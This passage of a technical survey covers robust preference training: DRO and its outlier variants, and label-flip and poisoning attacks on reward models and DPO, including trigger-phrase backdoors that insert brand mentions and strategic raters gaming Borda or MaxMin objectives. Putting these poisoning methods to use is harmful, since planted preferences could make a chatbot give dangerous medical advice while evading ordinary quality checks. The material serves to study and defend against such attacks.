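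On the original data, both DRO versions did worse than plain training on both measures, even for the worst-off group, and their accuracy swung from one pass over the data to the next. Their training losses fell steadily, so the optimiser was working. The researchers then removed the likely outliers in five rounds, each time training a plain model and deleting the 200 records it fitted worst. *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis (Zhai, 2025), reports that on the remaining 4,049 records the DRO versions became stable and overtook plain training. The researchers then flipped 20% of the labels at random. This barely affected plain training, but both DRO versions became inaccurate and unstable again.

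The deletion step is open to doubt because some of the 1,000 deleted records were probably honest but hard to predict. The flipping step is more reliable because the researchers knew which labels were false. But they flipped labels at random, and a strategic rater might have a larger effect.

The weakness also affects methods that do not optimise for a single worst case. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, 2025) use a smoother method that averages over many plausible distributions but still gives badly fitted batches more weight. They replaced 5% of the observations in a simulated regression with draws from a very different distribution. The training loss settled as usual, but performance on new data deteriorated until it was worse than that of ordinary least squares.

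The extra weight hardly matters for some models that have more parameters than records. Zhai proves that, for regression with linear models and very wide neural networks of this kind, any weighting scheme whose weights settle at positive values produces nearly the same model as plain training. That model fits every record exactly, including the false ones. DRO then does no more harm than plain training, but it gives no more protection against honest shift either. Strong regularisation or early stopping makes the weights matter again.

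### Dropping the worst fits first

Zhai and colleagues' repair, which they call DORO, removes the worst-fitting records before applying DRO to the rest. Its objective puts an optimistic step in front of the pessimistic one:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q,P')\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],\qquad \bar P=(1-\varepsilon)P'+\varepsilon H'$$

The minimum over $P'$ picks the most favourable way to remove a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, and the maximum then picks the worst population near what remains. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss. With a batch of 100 records, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and CVaR on the worst fifth, it ignores the 5 records with the highest losses and trains on the next 19. It selects again in every batch, so a record it ignores early in training can count later.

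The researchers tested DORO on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. The task was to recognise blond hair in 162,770 photographs for CelebA and toxic comments among 269,038 for CivilComments. The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst-off group.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.83 | 53.94 | 64.62 |
| CVaR | 68.22 | 66.44 | 63.90 |
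| CVaR with DORO | 69.11 | 72.17 | 68.00 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.32 | 67.76 | 65.55 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.22 | 68.33 | 67.19 |

DORO improved on DRO in every column, although some gains are within the margin of error. On CelebA, plain CVaR beat ordinary training by more than 12 points, so outliers don't always cancel the benefit of DRO.

These results depended on validation data that a developer may not have. The researchers chose the final models and settings by worst-group accuracy, which required a group label on every validation record, and they found no satisfactory way to choose without those labels. A developer who suspects the raters would also need validation data that the attackers hadn't touched. Accuracy also depended on the share of data discarded, $\varepsilon$. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and fell when the algorithm discarded much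 more.

Zhai and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group and $\sigma$ bounds the root-mean-square loss on honest data, the true loss in the worst-off group is at most three times the CVaR version of the DORO objective, or else at most

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

For a 10% group, with 5% of the records false, this comes to $6.9\sigma$. The definition of $\sigma$ already limits it to less than $3.2\sigma$ for a group of that size, so the theorem improves on that limit only when fewer than about 1% of the records are false. Protecting a small group therefore requires the false records to be much rarer than the group.

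The votes on the supplement show why. With 20 planted votes and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, DORO discards 20 of the 44 votes for B, recovers the honest 70%, and then fits 0.60 because of the DRO step. The table compares it with the earlier methods. (Lower losses are better, and a coin toss gets 0.693.)

| Method | All votes honest, 60% of patients prefer A | 20 planted votes, 70% of patients prefer A |
|---|---|---|
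| Plain training | 0.696 | 0.652 |
| DRO, radius 0.10 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| DORO, discarding 20% | 0.750 | 0.632 |
| Best possible | 0.673 | 0.611 |

DORO does best under attack and worst when all raters are honest. With honest raters, it discards the ratings of 20 of the 30 students who prefer B, so it estimates that nearly everyone prefers A and does worse than a coin toss for the patients.

DORO also fails badly if the planted votes give B a majority. With 40 planted votes, B leads by 64 to 56. When set to discard a third of the votes, DORO removes 40 honest votes for A and fits $p = 0.30$, for a loss of 0.950, whereas plain training would have fitted 0.47. Discarding the votes that fit worst amplifies whichever side has more votes, so it works only while the side most honest raters favor is ahead.

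### An assumption about honest data

Zhu and colleagues' work on generalized resilience suggests that worst-case training goes wrong here because it lacks an assumption made in robust statistics, which also studies worst cases. Robust statistics assumes that honest data are well behaved in some way and considers only well-behaved candidates for the honest distribution. A standard DRO set does not require its distributions to be well behaved.

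Their basic requirement is resilience, which means that deleting a small part of the data cannot move the mean very far. A distribution $P$ is resilient if

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_R[X]-\mathbb{E}_P[X]\big|\le\kappa\quad\text{for every } R \text{ obtained by deleting a share } \eta \text{ of } P$$

The five raters said that a patient with a cough should wait 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 days. Deleting any one of these answers moves their mean of 21 days by at most 0.75 days. If someone changes the 24 to 2,400, deleting that entry moves the mean by about 476 days, so the altered data are not resilient for any reasonable $\kappa$.

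To estimate the honest mean, Zhu and colleagues pick the resilient distribution closest to the data and take its mean. The honest distribution and the chosen one are each within $\varepsilon$ of the data in total variation, so they are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. It is therefore possible to delete a share $2\varepsilon$ from each and be left with the same distribution. If both are resilient to deletions of that size, the mean of what remains is within $\kappa$ of each original mean, so the two original means differ by at most $2\kappa$. This bound holds however extreme the attacker makes the false records.

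A total-variation DRO set around the altered data contains distributions in which the 2,400 becomes 24,000 or gets more weight. If the loss is unbounded, the worst case is infinite for every model. Researchers usually avoid this by bounding the loss or by choosing a KL or Wasserstein set. The worst case is then finite, but Zhu and colleagues' objection remains, because the worst distribution still tends to push outlying points further out. Requiring every distribution in the set to be resilient removes the problem, and Zhu and colleagues show that DRO is then the best possible estimator in the worst case, given unlimited data. They therefore attribute the problem to the distributions that the set admits, not to worst-case optimisation itself.

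When the goal is to learn a model rather than estimate a mean, generalized resilience has two conditions. The model that is best for all the honest data must still do well after any small share of that data is deleted, and any model that does well on the remaining data must also do well on the full data. A small group with unusual preferences makes the second condition harder to meet. For example, a chatbot may fit the ratings well without the patients' records but badly with them included.

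The resilience assumption doesn't help with votes on a single pair of answers, because each vote is a 0 or a 1, and a population in which 56% prefer caution satisfies it just as well as one in which 70% do. It becomes useful when records share features, so that planted votes about one supplement conflict with honest votes about similar drugs. An attacker who copies the ordinary pattern of disagreement would be much harder to exclude.

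### Covering shift and false records together

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) builds an assumption of this kind into the ambiguity set. In its model, applied to the chatbot, the students' honest records first differ from the patients' preferences by a Wasserstein distance of up to $\rho$, and then an attacker replaces up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the records with anything.

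Their distance ignores the share $\varepsilon$ of the data that would have to move farthest and measures the ordinary Wasserstein distance on the rest. The ambiguity set contains the distributions that are within $\rho$ of the data by this distance and whose spread (formally, covariance) stays below a fixed limit. The developer no longer has to choose an enormous radius because of a few records 1,000 units away, and the limit on spread keeps the worst-case distribution from adding more such records.

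With the spread scaled to at most 1 in every direction, the resulting model's loss exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$L\,\big(\rho+\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\,\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of values that describe a record and $L$ measures how steeply the best model's loss can change from one record to a nearby one. The $\rho$ term pays for honest shift and the other term for false records. Standard Wasserstein DRO has no such bound, and Nietert and colleagues describe simple regression problems in which false records make its excess loss grow without limit. They also prove that no method can improve on their bound in general, apart from the constant.

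Protection requires a larger radius when each record contains more values. With $d$ values per record and 5% false records, $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ is 0.7 for $d = 10$ and 14 for $d = 4{,}000$, a plausible length for a language model's embedding. If the loss depends on only $k$ combinations of those values, $k$ replaces $d$. The radius must also allow for sampling error. In the general bound, this error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ records, so with ten values per record, halving it takes 1,024 times as many records.

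To reach the full accuracy of the bound, the developer must also know in advance, at least roughly, the size of the honest shift and either the share of false records or the spread of honest data. Safe overestimates also work, but they reduce accuracy. The efficient algorithm requires a loss with a particular mathematical shape, which the absolute error of a linear regression has and the loss of a neural network generally doesn't.

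Nietert and colleagues tested their method on linear regression with up to 100 records. They shifted every output by 0.1, then multiplied the inputs of a tenth of the records by 8 and their outputs by −64. With $\varepsilon$ set to the true 10% or twice that, their method kept the excess loss low and did better than standard Wasserstein DRO. The researchers had designed the corruption so that the standard method's excess loss would grow without limit as the multipliers increased. Preference labels can't take such extreme values, so their method's advantage would probably be smaller on preference data.

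*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) later studied the same combination of threats in models that predict the time until an event such as a relapse. It assumes that the mix of patients changes after training and that some training records are false, and warns that ordinary worst-case training may fail when both happen.

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) builds its ambiguity set from Huber contamination, but the contamination occurs out of sample, in the data the model receives after training. A DRO method based on Huber's work therefore does not always protect against false training data.

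The most useful successor for preference training may be *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025). It estimates the Wasserstein DRO objective that clean data would have given, with an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, when an adversary corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the training data. Halving that error therefore means cutting the share of false records to a quarter. The paper assumes that honest data have limited spread, as Nietert and colleagues do, and supplies an efficient algorithm. The result covers generalized linear models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of fixed features, with convex losses whose slope is bounded. This includes a reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss, but not a language model that learns its own features during training.

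## Flipped labels in DPO training: shift-robust methods and trimming compared

Several research groups have deliberately flipped preference labels, trained models on the altered data, and measured how well different defences work. In the most direct comparison, WDPO and KLDPO withstood the most damaging attack better than any other method, largely because they keep the trained model close to the starting model whatever the raters report.

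### How few false labels it takes

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels but can't change the questions or answers. Such an attacker might open fake accounts, take over real ones or pay regular raters. The attacker tries to make a reward model favour or disfavour chosen outcomes. The experiments ranged from simulated robots to safety training for a language model with 7 billion parameters. In many cases, the best attacks succeeded almost every time by flipping 1% to 10% of the labels. In the safety setting, 0.3% was enough. For the medical chatbot, that would be 30 of the 10,000 comparisons, fewer than a single rater supplies.

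Existing defences against poisoning barely weakened the attack on safety training. Wu and colleagues point out that checking labels by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because an odd preference may be sincere.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) let the attacker edit questions and winning answers too. One test altered 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a chosen brand or political topic whenever a question contained a preset phrase. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the attack raised the frequency of mentions by an average of 37 percentage points in the 4-billion-parameter model and 82 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. In the Llama 2 family, the increase was 67 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger. Without the phrase, most models behaved almost normally, so ordinary quality checks would probably have missed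 the problem. Fu and colleagues also found a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect, which means that plotting one of the two on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line.

### Why each flip has a fixed effect

A record's gradient describes how it pushes the model's parameters during training. The effect of a false label is usually hard to predict because it changes as the model changes. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) showed in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that log-linear models, in which fixed features describe each answer, are an exception.

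Let $v$ be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one, and let $M$ be the model's margin in favour of the better answer. The DPO loss on this pair has the gradient

$$\text{correct label: } -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(M)\big)\,v \qquad\qquad \text{flipped label: } +\beta\,\sigma(M)\,v$$

Flipping a label changes the total gradient by $\beta v$ at every stage of training. This amount doesn't depend on the model's parameters because the weights for the original and flipped labels always add up to 1. At a margin of 2, for example, they are 0.12 and 0.88.

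This puts a lower limit on the number of flips an attacker needs. To make training settle on a chosen target model, the flips have to cancel the push of the honest records at that target. If every answer's features have length at most 1, then $v$ has length at most 2, and

$$\text{number of flips}\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

where $g$ is the sum of the honest gradients at the target. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\|g\| = 100$, the attacker needs at least 500 flips, which is as many records as the supplement maker's ten accounts supply. A target close to the honest model usually has a smaller $g$, so a narrow goal can be much cheaper than a complete change of behaviour.

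### Trimming by potential damage

The same three researchers used this property to build a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). They give each pair the score $s = \beta\|v\|$, the size of the change that a flip would cause. Reversing a label changes the sign of $v$ but not its length, so the developer can compute every score from the attacked data before training starts.

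The Trim-K method ranks the pairs by score, drops the top $K$ and trains DPO on the rest, where $K$ is the developer's upper limit on the number of false labels. This removes the pairs where a false label would have the most effect, including honestly labeled ones, without identifying who is lying. DORO, by contrast, drops the records that fit worst, and the attacker's labels influence which records those are.

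Ignoring the labels has a drawback. A pair scores high when its two answers differ greatly, as they might when one warns a patient about a drug and the other reassures them. Those may be the comparisons the developer most wants the chatbot to learn from. Soft-Trim-K therefore keeps every pair and shrinks the weights of the top $K$. In the main experiment, where $K$ was 48,000, the highest-ranked pair kept 9% of its weight and the pair ranked 28,001st kept 37%. Pairs below the cutoff kept their full weight.

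Yang and colleagues split the resulting error in the gradient into two parts:

$$\text{total error}\;=\;\text{cost of trimming}\;+\;\text{surviving attack}$$

The cost of trimming is the change that dropping the pairs would cause if every label were honest. The surviving attack is the effect of the false labels among the pairs that remain. If there are $N$ pairs and $\delta$ is the highest score still in the data, it is at most

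$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

With 160,000 pairs and $K = 48{,}000$, this comes to $0.43\,\delta$. The bound holds for any choice of up to $K$ flips, even by an attacker who knows the defence. If training stays within a limited region and some other assumptions hold, the trained parameters differ from the honest ones by at most the total error divided by a measure of the loss function's curvature. The curvature may be small, which would make this bound very loose. A penalty on moving away from the starting model increases the curvature, but it also limits how far the model can move toward what honest raters want.

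None of this proves that trimming is better than leaving the data alone. Under plain DPO, the worst $K$ flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The general upper bound on the error from trimming already includes that whole amount. Trim-K is therefore better only if dropping the pairs introduces much less error than the bound allows, which depends on how much the dropped pairs differ from the rest.

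### Results with 48,000 flipped labels

Yang and colleagues ran their main test on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a public collection of compared answers. They used a small text encoder to turn each answer into 384 numbers, then trained a log-linear model on those numbers rather than training a language model. Each attack reversed 30% of the labels, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what happens in practice.

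The measure was the average KL divergence between each trained model and a model trained with plain DPO on the clean labels, over 5,000 held-out questions with 100 candidate answers each. A divergence of zero means that the two models behave identically. It doesn't measure how good either model's answers are.

The random attack reversed labels at random. The high-impact attack reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs. In the targeted attack, the attacker knew the whole dataset and chose flips to push the model towards a point as far from the starting model as the honest model was, but in the opposite direction. Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K used the true number of flips as $K$. "Regularised" in the table means training included a quadratic penalty on distance from the starting model.

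| Method | No attack | Random | High-impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
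| Dr.DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Under the high-impact attack, hard trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and soft trimming reduced it to 0.064. This was the best possible case for Trim-K, because the attacker had flipped exactly the pairs that it drops. Trim-K therefore removed every false label, and the remaining 0.018 came entirely from discarding data. Dropping the same number of pairs from clean data gave the same distance.

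The targeted attack was harder to defend against. Trim-K removed 20,232 of the 48,000 false labels, but it also removed 27,768 honest ones, so the false share of the remaining data fell only from 30% to 25%. The resulting model was further from the honest model than the one trained with no defence, at a distance of 0.335 compared with 0.289.

Trimming helped when combined with regularisation, though regularisation accounted for most of the total improvement. Regularised DPO scored 0.1296, and adding Trim-K reduced this to 0.1176, a 9.3% improvement. Dropping the same number of pairs at random gave a worse result, so the trimming scores contributed to the gain.

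Parameter distance from the honest model gives one measure of how much a model learned from the honest raters. The target model was about 40 units from the honest model, and the starting model was halfway between them, about 20 units from each. After training, attacked DPO was 30.7 units from the honest model and regularised Trim-K was 21.2 units from it. By this measure, the defence kept the attacker from moving the model much further from the honest one, but training brought it no closer.

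The theory behind Trim-K doesn't carry over to language models, because their features change during training and the effect of a flip changes with them. Yang and colleagues made a first attempt with a very small neural network of eight hidden units, trained on 6,000 pairs. Under a targeted attack on 30% of the labels, the distance was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularised DPO and 0.115 for regularised Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps improved the distance for regularised Trim-K to 0.106.

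### Why WDPO and KLDPO barely moved

Under the targeted attack, WDPO and KLDPO were the closest to the honest model, at distances of 0.103 and 0.107. Without an attack, they were among the furthest from it, at 0.096 and 0.089. The false labels had little effect on these models, but the honest labels seem to have had limited influence too.

For WDPO, the reason is its Wasserstein penalty, which in a log-linear model is a multiple of the squared distance from the starting model, much like the quadratic penalty in regularised DPO. With the settings in this test, the Wasserstein penalty was about ten times as strong as the quadratic one at the start of training. KLDPO has no such penalty, but its extra weight on badly fitted pairs probably discourages confident predictions in either direction. Yang and colleagues also capped those weights at 10, so a few false labels could not dominate an update.

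This fits the earlier example with planted votes, in which DRO made the model's preference harder to reverse but easier to erase. The targeted attack here tried to reverse the preference, so the model's caution helped. An attacker who only wanted the chatbot to stop warning patients might succeed more easily against a cautious model.

WDPO still protected against this attack, leaving the model about a third as far from the honest model as plain DPO did. Under random flips, WDPO had the larger error, 0.098 compared with 0.041 for plain DPO. That comparison is somewhat unfair to WDPO, because the test counts any departure from plain DPO as an error, including caution that might help a different group of users. The test also used one setting for each method and a single targeted attack, and another radius could change the ranking.

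### Corrections for random mistakes

rDPO and Dr.DPO, two methods for noisy labels, did far worse than plain DPO under the targeted attack. rDPO assumes that each label has the same independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. If $\ell(M)$ is the ordinary DPO loss at margin $M$, rDPO uses

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(M)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-M)}{1-2\varepsilon}\;=\;\ell(M)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,M$$

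If the assumption is right, the average of this loss over the noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on the true ones. Random mistakes move every vote towards an even split, and rDPO corrects for this. For example, if 73% of raters prefer the cautious answer and 30% of all labels flip at random, the observed share falls to about 59%, and rDPO recovers the 73%.

If an attacker chooses the 30 flips in every 100 labels and takes them all from the cautious side, the observed share favoring the cautious answer is 43%. rDPO corrects this share as if the flips were random, which lowers it to 32.5%. That implies a stronger preference for the reassuring answer and is further from the truth. rDPO was the best method under random flips, with a distance of 0.010, but under the targeted attack its distance was 1.079, more than three times that of plain DPO.

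Dr.DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, whereas KLDPO gives them more. At the temperature that Yang and colleagues used, this exactly cancels the extra weight that DPO gives to a label the model disagrees with, so a true and a false label on the same pair have equal influence. But if the false labels steer the model, the honest labels then have the higher loss, and Dr.DPO gives less weight to those instead. Dr.DPO scored 1.066 under the targeted attack.

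Jian and Yang tested the same two methods against TPO, this time by training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the emotional texts from their shift experiments. They reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and measured accuracy on clean test pairs. They turned on only TPO's label penalty, which discourages large positive margins, whereas the extra term in rDPO rewards them.

All the methods got worse as the share of false labels rose. With random flips, rDPO did best, and TPO generally beat plain DPO. When the researchers instead flipped the pairs on which the reward model was most certain, Dr.DPO did well at low rates, but TPO was the most accurate at higher rates. A method designed for honest shift can therefore give partial protection against deliberately flipped labels. Jian and Yang suggest that the penalty helps by limiting overconfidence. It doesn't weaken a false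 label that contradicts the model's preference, because it applies only once the model's preference matches the label.

The attack was simpler than the targeted one in Yang and colleagues' test because it was not designed to produce a particular model. Jian and Yang also tuned each method on validation data with clean labels, which a real developer may not have.

### Trimmed likelihood and sparse outliers

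Mandal and colleagues use the labels to decide what to drop. Their method fits a reward model, keeps the share $1-\varepsilon$ of records that are most likely under that model, refits the model to those records, and repeats until the improvement is small. Because their attacker can alter answers as well as labels, the method filters out records with extreme features before this fitting begins. In the versions for less varied data, it then looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward consistent with the remaining uncertainty. Like DORO, these versions follow an optimistic step, the trimming, with a pessimistic one, the worst-case choice of reward.

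The remaining damage depends on how varied the records are. If the paired answers differ in every relevant feature, the loss in performance is almost proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker conditions, it is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. With 1% false records, these three factors are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, and each is multiplied by constants that grow with the number of features and the length of the task. The results apply to problems with linear rewards. Mandal and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in a grid world and left language models to later work.

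Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, avoid dropping records altogether. Their method, R³M, supposes that most labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a few contain an individual error. It adds a correction $\delta$ to each record's margin and charges a price $\lambda$ for using it:

$$-\log\sigma(M+\delta)+\lambda|\delta|,\qquad \delta=\max\Big(\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}-M,\;0\Big)$$

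Here $M$ is the margin in favour of the recorded winner. The correction raises any margin below $\log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$ to that threshold, so no record has a weight above $\lambda$ in the model's update. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a margin of 2 in favour of the cautious answer, a true label and a false label on the same pair both have a weight of 0.1. Without the correction, the true label would have a weight of 0.12 and the false label 0.88.

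The developer doesn't have to state the share of false labels but does have to tune $\lambda$. The guarantee also assumes that false labels are sparse. Its error bound contains the number of false labels divided by the total number of labels, so the bound approaches zero only if false labels grow more slowly than the dataset. This condition would hold if false labels grew from 100 among 10,000 records to 1,000 among a million, but not if ten paid accounts always supplied 5% of the records.

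The theorem also can't show that the corrections help. It sets the penalty on a correction so high (equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ in the formula above) that $\delta$ is zero for every record, which makes R³M the same as ordinary training.

Bukharin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on two public preference datasets without adding any errors, and had another language model compare its answers with those of the model before preference training. The R³M version of DPO won 64.1% of these comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, while plain DPO won 59.9% and 57.7%. R³M also stayed ahead after the researchers flipped some labels at random.

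The R³M paper tested deliberately chosen flips only on simulated robots, where it reversed the pairs with the clearest difference in quality. In one task, with about 6% of the labels reversed, R³M reached 90% of the performance that training on the true reward would have given, compared with 94% for ordinary training. With about a quarter reversed, R³M did better than ordinary training, at 21% compared with 9%, but neither result was usable.

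### Guessing how many labels are false

Trim-K requires an upper limit on the number of false labels, trimmed likelihood requires $\varepsilon$, and rDPO requires the rate of random error. To test the effect of a wrong limit, Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack on 20% of the labels in three datasets of 6,000 pairs each and varied the assumed share of false labels from 0% to 32%. Regularised trimming stayed closer to the honest model than plain DPO throughout, even when the assumed share was far too low for the guarantee to hold. Without regularisation, trimming more pairs generally made the results worse.

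They also tried choosing $K$ by comparing the trained models with the honest one, which a real developer couldn't do. Even then, only 15 of the 36 chosen values were at least as large as the true number of flips, so a value of $K$ that works well is not an estimate of how many raters lied.

The defences didn't reliably help against smaller attacks. With 5% of the labels reversed, the share that the supplement maker's ten accounts supply, plain DPO was 0.010 to 0.015 from the honest model on the three datasets. All the regularised methods were about twice as far away or more, and trimming alone brought no consistent improvement. This test used two candidate answers per question, so the figures aren't comparable with those in the table.

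But these distances are averages over many unrelated questions. The supplement maker cares about only one question, and flipping 24 of the 10,000 comparisons is enough to reverse the majority on it. The chatbot could then give dangerous advice about that supplement while its average distance from the honest model stayed close to zero.

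## One labeler who exaggerates: strategyproof learning and the median

The attackers in the label-flipping experiments could submit a limited number of false labels and wanted to distort a model. A more ordinary threat is a rater with a stake in the result, such as the student who owns shares in the supplement company, or one who can't stand long answers. This rater has 50 comparisons to fill in and an opinion about how the finished chatbot should behave, and lies only if lying leads to a chatbot they like better. The developer can therefore try choosing a training method under which lying doesn't get the rater a chatbot they prefer, although this wouldn't stop a vandal.

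Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine how far this can work. In their model, each of $k$ raters (whom they call labelers) judges an answer by a weighted sum of known features, such as its length or the number of warnings. Rater $i$ has the weights $\theta_i$. The rater's utility $J_i(\pi)$ is the average score, by those weights, of the answers that the finished chatbot $\pi$ gives. The developer wants to maximise social welfare, the average utility of all raters:

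$$W(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k J_i(\pi)$$

The model assumes that the raters represent the users, which rules out natural preference shift.

Each rater receives a fixed list of $n$ pairs. An honest rater chooses between the answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that their true weights imply, and a strategic rater chooses as if they had some other weights. Write $D_i$ for rater $i$'s honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ for the false ones and $D_{-i}$ for everyone else's. A training method is strategyproof if

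$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i,D_{-i}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(\tilde D_i,D_{-i}))\big]$$

for every rater, every false set of weights and every possible set of labels from the others. If lying can gain a rater at most $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof. (This $\varepsilon$ is an amount of utility, not a share of the data.)

Methods that maximise average utility fail this test. Suppose one rater cares only about precise drug names and another only about plain explanations. Answer $a$ scores 0.5 on both features, while answer $b$ scores 0.75 on drug names and 0 on plain explanations. With honest reports, $a$ wins with an average utility of 0.5 against 0.375. Now suppose the first rater pretends to dislike plain explanations as much as they like drug names. Their reported utility from $a$ drops to 0, which lowers the average for $a$ to 0.25, so $b$ wins with 0.375.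 The first rater's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

One rater who lies can make an answer with almost no true utility win. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction with eleven raters, ten care only about safety warnings, with a weight of 0.1 each. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a brand, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about bullet points. Answer $a$ scores 0.990 on warnings and zero on everything else. Answer $b$ scores 0.1 on brand mentions, 0.995 on bullet points and zero on warnings. By the true weights, the total utility is 0.99 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. If the eleventh rater claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, the reported total for $b$ becomes 0.995 and $b$ wins. Lowering $b$'s score on brand mentions brings its true total as close to zero as one likes, and $b$ still wins.

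This extreme case depends on giving one rater as much weight as the other ten combined. A developer could prevent it by scaling each rater's weights to the same length. But scaling doesn't fix the example with drug names. The false weights become 0.71 and −0.71, and $b$ still wins by a total of 0.53 to 0.50.

### Lies about a third answer

Raters can manipulate ordinary preference training, which uses one reward model for everybody, in a different way. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the connection to Borda voting that An and Du describe. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often and supply unlimited data, the learned reward ranks the answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Voters have long known how to exploit this rule by ranking a strong rival to their favorite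 below options they like less.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the cautious answer about the supplement to the reassuring one, and the other 40 prefer the reassuring one. All 100 rank an off-topic answer last. If the 40 pretend to prefer the off-topic answer to the cautious one, the Borda counts change as follows.

| Answer | All raters honest | 40 raters bury the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
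| Cautious | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Reassuring | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Off-topic | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The reassuring answer now gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters still choose the cautious one when they compare the two directly. A developer who checked only that pair would find no false labels, because nobody lied about it. In this example, 21 liars are enough to put the reassuring answer ahead, and a single liar could be enough if the contest were closer.

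### A small group that claims to be desperate

Training for the worst-off group makes exaggeration even more powerful. *MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), first sorts raters into groups by assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. It then trains the chatbot to raise the expected reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

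With honest raters, MaxMin training protects minorities well. In experiments where GPT-4 simulated the raters and one group outnumbered the other ten to one, an ordinary reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's. On another dataset, the minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time. With ordinary training on a ten-to-one mixture, the minority preferred the trained model's answers 45% of the time.

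But the number of people in a group doesn't appear in the objective. Suppose the developer has to choose between two policies, A and B, and three groups value them like this:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A, if group 3 lies | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With honest reports, A wins. If group 3 reports only 0.1 for A, B wins, and group 3's true utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9. This happens whether group 3 contains half of the raters or 2% of them. At 2%, an average weighted by group size would still choose A, by about 0.74 to 0.51.

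Raters submit comparisons, not scores, so group 3 would have to lie by choosing B too often. If B's value stays at 0.9, then under the Bradley–Terry formula this lie means choosing B 69% of the time instead of 57%, which an auditor would struggle to notice. But group 3 first needs its own reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting step on two groups of equal size, so their results don't show how easily a handful of accounts could form a separate group.

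### Why full honesty can cost almost everything

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method will have some preferences for which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible social welfare. For the medical chatbot's 200 raters, that is 0.5%.

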